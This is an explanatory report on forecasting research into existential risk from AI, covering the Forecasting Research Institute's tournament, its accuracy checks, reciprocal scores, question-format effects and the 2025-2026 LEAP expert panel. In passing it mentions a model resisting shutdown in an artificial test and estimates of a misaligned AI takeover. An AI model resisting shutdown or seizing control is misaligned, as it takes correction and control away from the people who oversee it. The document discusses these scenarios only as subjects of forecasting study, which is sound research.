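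The question FRI labeled "evidence of misalignment" was the quick version of the evaluators' question. Despite the label, it was about what AI models can do, not whether they have harmful goals. It named only ARC Evals, while the longer version also allowed a finding by a similar project. A yes should therefore have been at least as likely on the longer version, but the concerned group's median was 40% for the quick version and 25% for the longer one. Some forecasters evidently lowered their forecasts after thinking about the question for an hour.

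The answer to either version is yes only if evaluators conclude that leading models have all three abilities. In the longer version, they have to base this on real-world conditions or a close simulation, and a panel settles any disagreement between projects. A model that resisted shutdown in an artificial test could worry people without meeting this standard. The answer cannot be no before the deadline, so in December 2026 the concerned group could not yet take comfort from the absence of a finding.

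### Better questions from interviews

In a separate project from May 2022 to October 2023, FRI tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those already on forecasting websites. It interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

Interviewees first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the XPT's definition. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise their forecast a lot. After choosing the best one, they repeated the exercise for two later dates, looking for stronger warning signs along the same path. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that splits at each event into one branch where it happens and one where it doesn't. Each branch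 ends in a revised forecast of extinction. FRI offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

FRI's staff turned the ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and FRI used their answers to help choose a smaller set. The same forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of those. FRI eventually compared 13 of its own questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

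FRI's questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, measured as a percentage of the value of certainty, and the difference was statistically significant. FRI's questions about 2050 to 2070 were eleven times as informative, but with so few forecasters this could have been chance. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, scored 6.3% among the superforecasters. The most informative popular question, about whether researchers would solve the alignment of superhuman AI, scored 0.28%.

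This comparison favors FRI's questions because the same superforecasters had helped select them for being informative, whereas FRI chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them. As a check, FRI also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the ranking. These were worth 0.02% and 0.26% of certainty, no better than the best popular question. The study therefore supports interviewing experts and then filtering their ideas, but it doesn't show that an expert's idea is usually better than a popular question. The method is also expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each.

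For both the superforecasters and a separate group of eleven concerned experts, the most informative question about 2030 was whether AI systems in some country would prevent many people from using their money, voting, traveling, going online or getting certain homes and jobs. On average, superforecasters would multiply their forecast of extinction by 13 if this happened, while the experts would roughly double theirs.

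Otherwise the groups differed much as they had in the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters learned more from concrete harms, and experts also cared about alignment. For the experts, learning whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070 was worth nearly 15% as much as certainty about the outcome, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in the collaboration and FRI had drawn the experts from the list of candidates for it.

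The experts' answers also suggest why events by 2030 would settle so little. Knowing the answer to a question about 2050 to 2070 would be, on average, 5.9% as valuable to them as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, compared with only 0.63% for a question about 2030. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small sample. A forecaster could learn much more about the risk from the state of the world in 2060 than in 2030, but by 2060 it may be too late to act.

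## How much weight each group's forecasts deserve

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so readers have to decide whom to believe from indirect evidence. The XPT's short-run questions are a good place to start, because in 2022 the same people forecast both the risk of extinction and things like AI test scores and the price of hydrogen.

### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants' forecasts against those answers and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened. Its figures come from the institute's summary of the same research, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

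| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
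| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

All four results came from the same advances in language models, so together they probably favor the experts' view of AI progress over the other group's by little more than a single result would, or a factor of two to four. Multiplying the first four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. The experts didn't foresee these results either, giving them on average only a one-in-four chance.

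Experts did worse than superforecasters on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come partly from a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

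Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

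Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The group medians may have been slightly better than the no-change formula, but they didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change formula would also correctly predict human survival every year until extinction happened, so doing well on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would recognize an exception.

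FRI then divided participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared the quarters' median forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A modest link could still exist, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill.

A bigger obstacle is that worried and unworried participants mostly expected the same near future. According to a passage from the full study, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two groups give an event similar probabilities, its outcome can't favor either group by much.

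### Faster progress and higher risk

The groups did differ somewhat in accuracy on the AI benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't mean they also underestimated the risk, because progress is only one part of a forecast of catastrophe. Ruth, the invented forecaster whose chain of steps led to a 0.36% chance of extinction, gave a 50% chance that powerful AI would exist early enough. If events since 2022 convinced her that it certainly would, and she changed nothing else, her forecast would double to 0.72%, which is less than a quarter of the experts' 3%.

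Her later steps might also change, moving her forecast up or down. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, which would raise her forecast. But they may also become alarmed sooner, which would lower it. Three concerned participants in the 2023 study noted this when they lowered their own forecasts. The skeptics in that study already expected powerful AI by 2100, so a higher AI score on a mathematics test gives them little reason to change their minds.

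The benchmark results still weaken one reason some XPT teams gave for low forecasts in 2022, their doubt that existing methods would lead to powerful AI. Anyone who relied heavily on that reason should have raised their forecast since then, but how much depends on their other reasons, which the benchmarks didn't test.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. FRI also plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk. A clear pattern would be more relevant to the forecasts for 2100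 than any result from the first 38 questions.

### Predicting other forecasters

The XPT's other early measure of credibility is the reciprocal score, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. Participants with higher scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, and the pattern held for every source of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group:

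| Median forecast for AI | All superforecasters | Top-fifth superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Top-fifth experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters is much smaller among the top scorers. In that subset, the experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 is 1.6 times the superforecasters', compared with 5.6 times in the full groups. For extinction, it is 2.7 times, compared with eight. If reciprocal scores identify the best long-range forecasters, the superforecasters' 0.38% median for extinction may even be too high.

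Hadshar considers it plausible that the scores do this but says there isn't enough evidence to show it. People who are good at predicting other people's forecasts tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts for 2100. The expert column is also fragile because each median comes from only five people, so it is a single person's answer.

Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests this is because superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Knowing each other's opinions helps with this kind of score but has little to do with AI.

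That explains the difference between the groups, but not why low forecasts went with high scores among the experts. People may assume that others think as they do. Suppose Priya puts AI extinction at 0.5%, Tomas puts it at 20%, and each predicts that both groups will agree with them. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%. Priya misses by 0.12 and 2.5 percentage points, while Tomas misses by 19.6 and 17. If the score depends on squared distances in percentage points, his total penalty is more than 100 times hers, even though neither of them tried to understand other people.

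Under the same rule, someone who predicted zero for both groups would do nearly as well as Priya. When the true medians are so close to zero, a guess can be far too high in percentage points but not far too low. Low forecasts could therefore be correlated with good reciprocal scores even if worried participants understood AI better. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts, as Tomas does.

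These high scores are weak evidence for low forecasts. They would be stronger evidence if FRI showed that the best predictors were also more accurate on the resolved AI questions, or that the pattern holds among people whose own forecasts were similar.

### How people came to be experts and superforecasters

The experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters (42% of experts had attended a meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters), but they also had more experience with the subject. In FRI's survey, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks.

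Expertise is hard to separate from prior belief in a field that people join because they are worried. If 1,000 students read the arguments about AI risk and the 100 who find them most alarming make it their career, the median member of that 100 will be more worried than about 95% of the students, whether the arguments are good or bad. A survey of these specialists would produce high estimates of the risk even if years of study had changed nobody's mind.

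One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement suggested that the choice to take part had selected the experts a second time. Spending months on a forecasting contest is a normal hobby for superforecasters but unusual for academics, so the experts who agreed may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting university staff and doctoral students from unrelated fields as a comparison group. FRI did neither in the XPT, so this explanation is still a guess.

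Another comment on the same announcement gives evidence that experts did not merely repeat the movement's opinions. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%. Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, one of the best known in effective altruism, is only 0.1%, even though it covers a broader kind of catastrophe over a longer period. However, the 42% covers experts in every field, and the share may have been higher among AI experts than among nuclear experts.

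Selection affects superforecasters too. They earned the title on short-run questions, which usually reward people who expect little change. Hadshar notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, long-range forecasts or unprecedented events. Forecasting AI extinction involves all three. Another reader of the announcement said that Philip Tetlock doubted forecasts so far ahead would be useful.

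Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters might give low estimates because they know too little about these risks, or experts might give high ones because they are biased. Both explanations could be true. The evidence on selection is a reason to move some way from each group's median toward the other's, but it doesn't show how far.

### Good forecasters with high estimates

The forecasts of Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, are a test of the idea that skill at forecasting leads to low estimates of AI risk. Thirteen of its members gave a combined estimate of 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no catastrophe before AI reaches roughly the level Carlsmith described. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance.

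The numbers are hard to compare because the two questions differ. A takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity would not count as an XPT catastrophe, while a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen could cause an XPT catastrophe without any takeover. But the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The superforecasters could have accepted Samotsvety's 25% chance of a takeover and kept their own 2.13% chance of a catastrophe only if they believed that at most about one takeover in twelve would kill a tenth of humanity.

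A reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that, after his 2023 forecasting contest, Scott Alexander had named Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford among those with the best evidence of real skill. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny, that these forecasters might share a community as well as skill, and that people who already agree with them are more likely to notice the pattern. Samotsvety's forecast shows that skilled forecasters can give a high estimate, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because its members' record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions with nearer deadlines.

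### Percentages and odds

All these comparisons assume that a forecaster who writes 0.38% believes the probability is close to 0.38%. FRI's survey of the public gives a reason to doubt this. When FRI asked for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. When it asked for odds and listed the odds of other unlikely events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

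The experiment changed the format and the examples at the same time, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One suspected that the examples, a list of very rare events, encouraged very small answers. Another blamed the format, because people mostly hear percentages about things like elections, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%, and odds about things like lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may find 0.1% suitably low and 1 in 1,000 alarmingly high, although they are the same probability.

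The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes other than pathogens was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. That is roughly 650 times the public's 1 in 15 million, even though it excludes any risk from AI, war or disease. The question format may have biased the public's answers both times, making them too low when given as odds and too high when given as percentages.

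FRI didn't try the odds version on the XPT's participants. Even if it affected them much less than the public, it could change how the two groups compare. The reader who raised the issue imagined that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' forecasts a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, making the experts' forecast slightly lower. Nothing suggests that the real effect is that large, but without the experiment, nobody knows how much of the eightfold gap on extinction would remain under a different question format.

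### The reviewers' statistical objections

In the summer of 2024, two reviewers assessed FRI's working paper on the tournament for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The first review was *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that the AI model Claude wrote at the Unjournal's request, the statistical criticisms were that the confidence intervals didn't properly capture uncertainty, that FRI hadn't estimated dependence or performed statistical inference, and that its methods of combining forecasts weren't appropriate.

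Even a small correlation among forecasts can make a group look much more certain than it is. Suppose that each pair of 88 forecasts has a correlation of 0.1, a number invented for illustration. The average of *n* forecasts with this correlation is about as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.1) independent ones, which here is about nine. A confidence interval that treats all 88 as independent would be about a third as wide as it should be. Medians behave a little differently from averages, but the same problem can affect them.

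The method of combining forecasts matters most to someone who wants a single number. An equally weighted average of the two groups' medians is 7.1% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.7% for extinction. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead, as many forecasters prefer, gives 5.2% and 1.1%. The ordinary average therefore puts the extinction figure more than 50% higher, even though both methods weight the groups equally.

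The reviewers also asked whether FRI had adequately considered bias from dropouts, and whether seeing earlier estimates had anchored participants' answers. According to *Deep Analysis*, the 2025 journal article reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, and that FRI included data from dropouts in the relevant analyses. The final medians therefore probably include forecasts from people who missed some of the debate.

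The article keeps the medians and the same type of confidence interval, but it adds a discussion of anonymity. It concedes that FRI may have made a mistake by not keeping participants anonymous after the first stage, because people change their minds more easily in private. *Deep Analysis* also quotes the Unjournal as saying that the authors had not responded to the reviews in writing.

These objections are reasons to treat the medians as rough and to pay little attention to differences much smaller than the gap between the groups. None of them favors one group over the other.

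### What forecasters said in 2025 and 2026

Karger compared the XPT to the surveys in which economists have forecast inflation since the 1960s, and said FRI hoped to track beliefs about existential risk over time in a similar way. In June 2025 FRI launched a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which it intends to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, reports on the survey's first three rounds, which covered general AI progress, scientific discovery and AI adoption.

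The eighth round took place in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

FRI defined AGI here as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This definition is easier to meet than the XPT survey's, which required AGI to substitute fully for human labor. The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it doesn't. With that chance included, the experts' overall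 probability of AGI reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%. They gave a conditional probability of 75% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere around 2057.

Even with those qualifications, superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts. In 2022 their median for "advanced AI" was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The panels include different people and define the milestones differently, so the 13-year difference between the superforecasters' medians doesn't show that the same people changed their forecasts. However, LEAP asked one question twice, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

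| LEAP forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of AI's impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same question in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest such task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

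Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance about twice as much as experts did, which cut the gap between the groups by roughly half. Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours by METR's measure. On 8 May, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the measure had risen by most of the amount that forecasters expected by the end of the year.

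Superforecasters now expect AI to be nearly as important as experts expect it to be, and more of them expect its effects to be good. This resembles the position of the 2023 skeptics. But answers about AI's overall impact on the United States don't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who saw a 95% chance of a very good outcome and a 5% chance of extinction could still truthfully choose "positive".

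Forecasts that depend on what panelists will later say also need careful reading. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanked FRI for correcting an error in how it had reported such a question. A forecast that 30% of a panel will choose a scenario doesn't mean the scenario has a 30% chance of happening. If every panelist considered it slightly less likely than its rival, none might choose it.

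FRI's other recent studies concern different outcomes. In a pilot survey with FRI, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI might speed up its own development and how that might affect society. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects.

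The June 2026 results include no new probability of AI catastrophe or extinction, and FRI does not appear to have published medians for the XPT's questions newer than those from October 2022.
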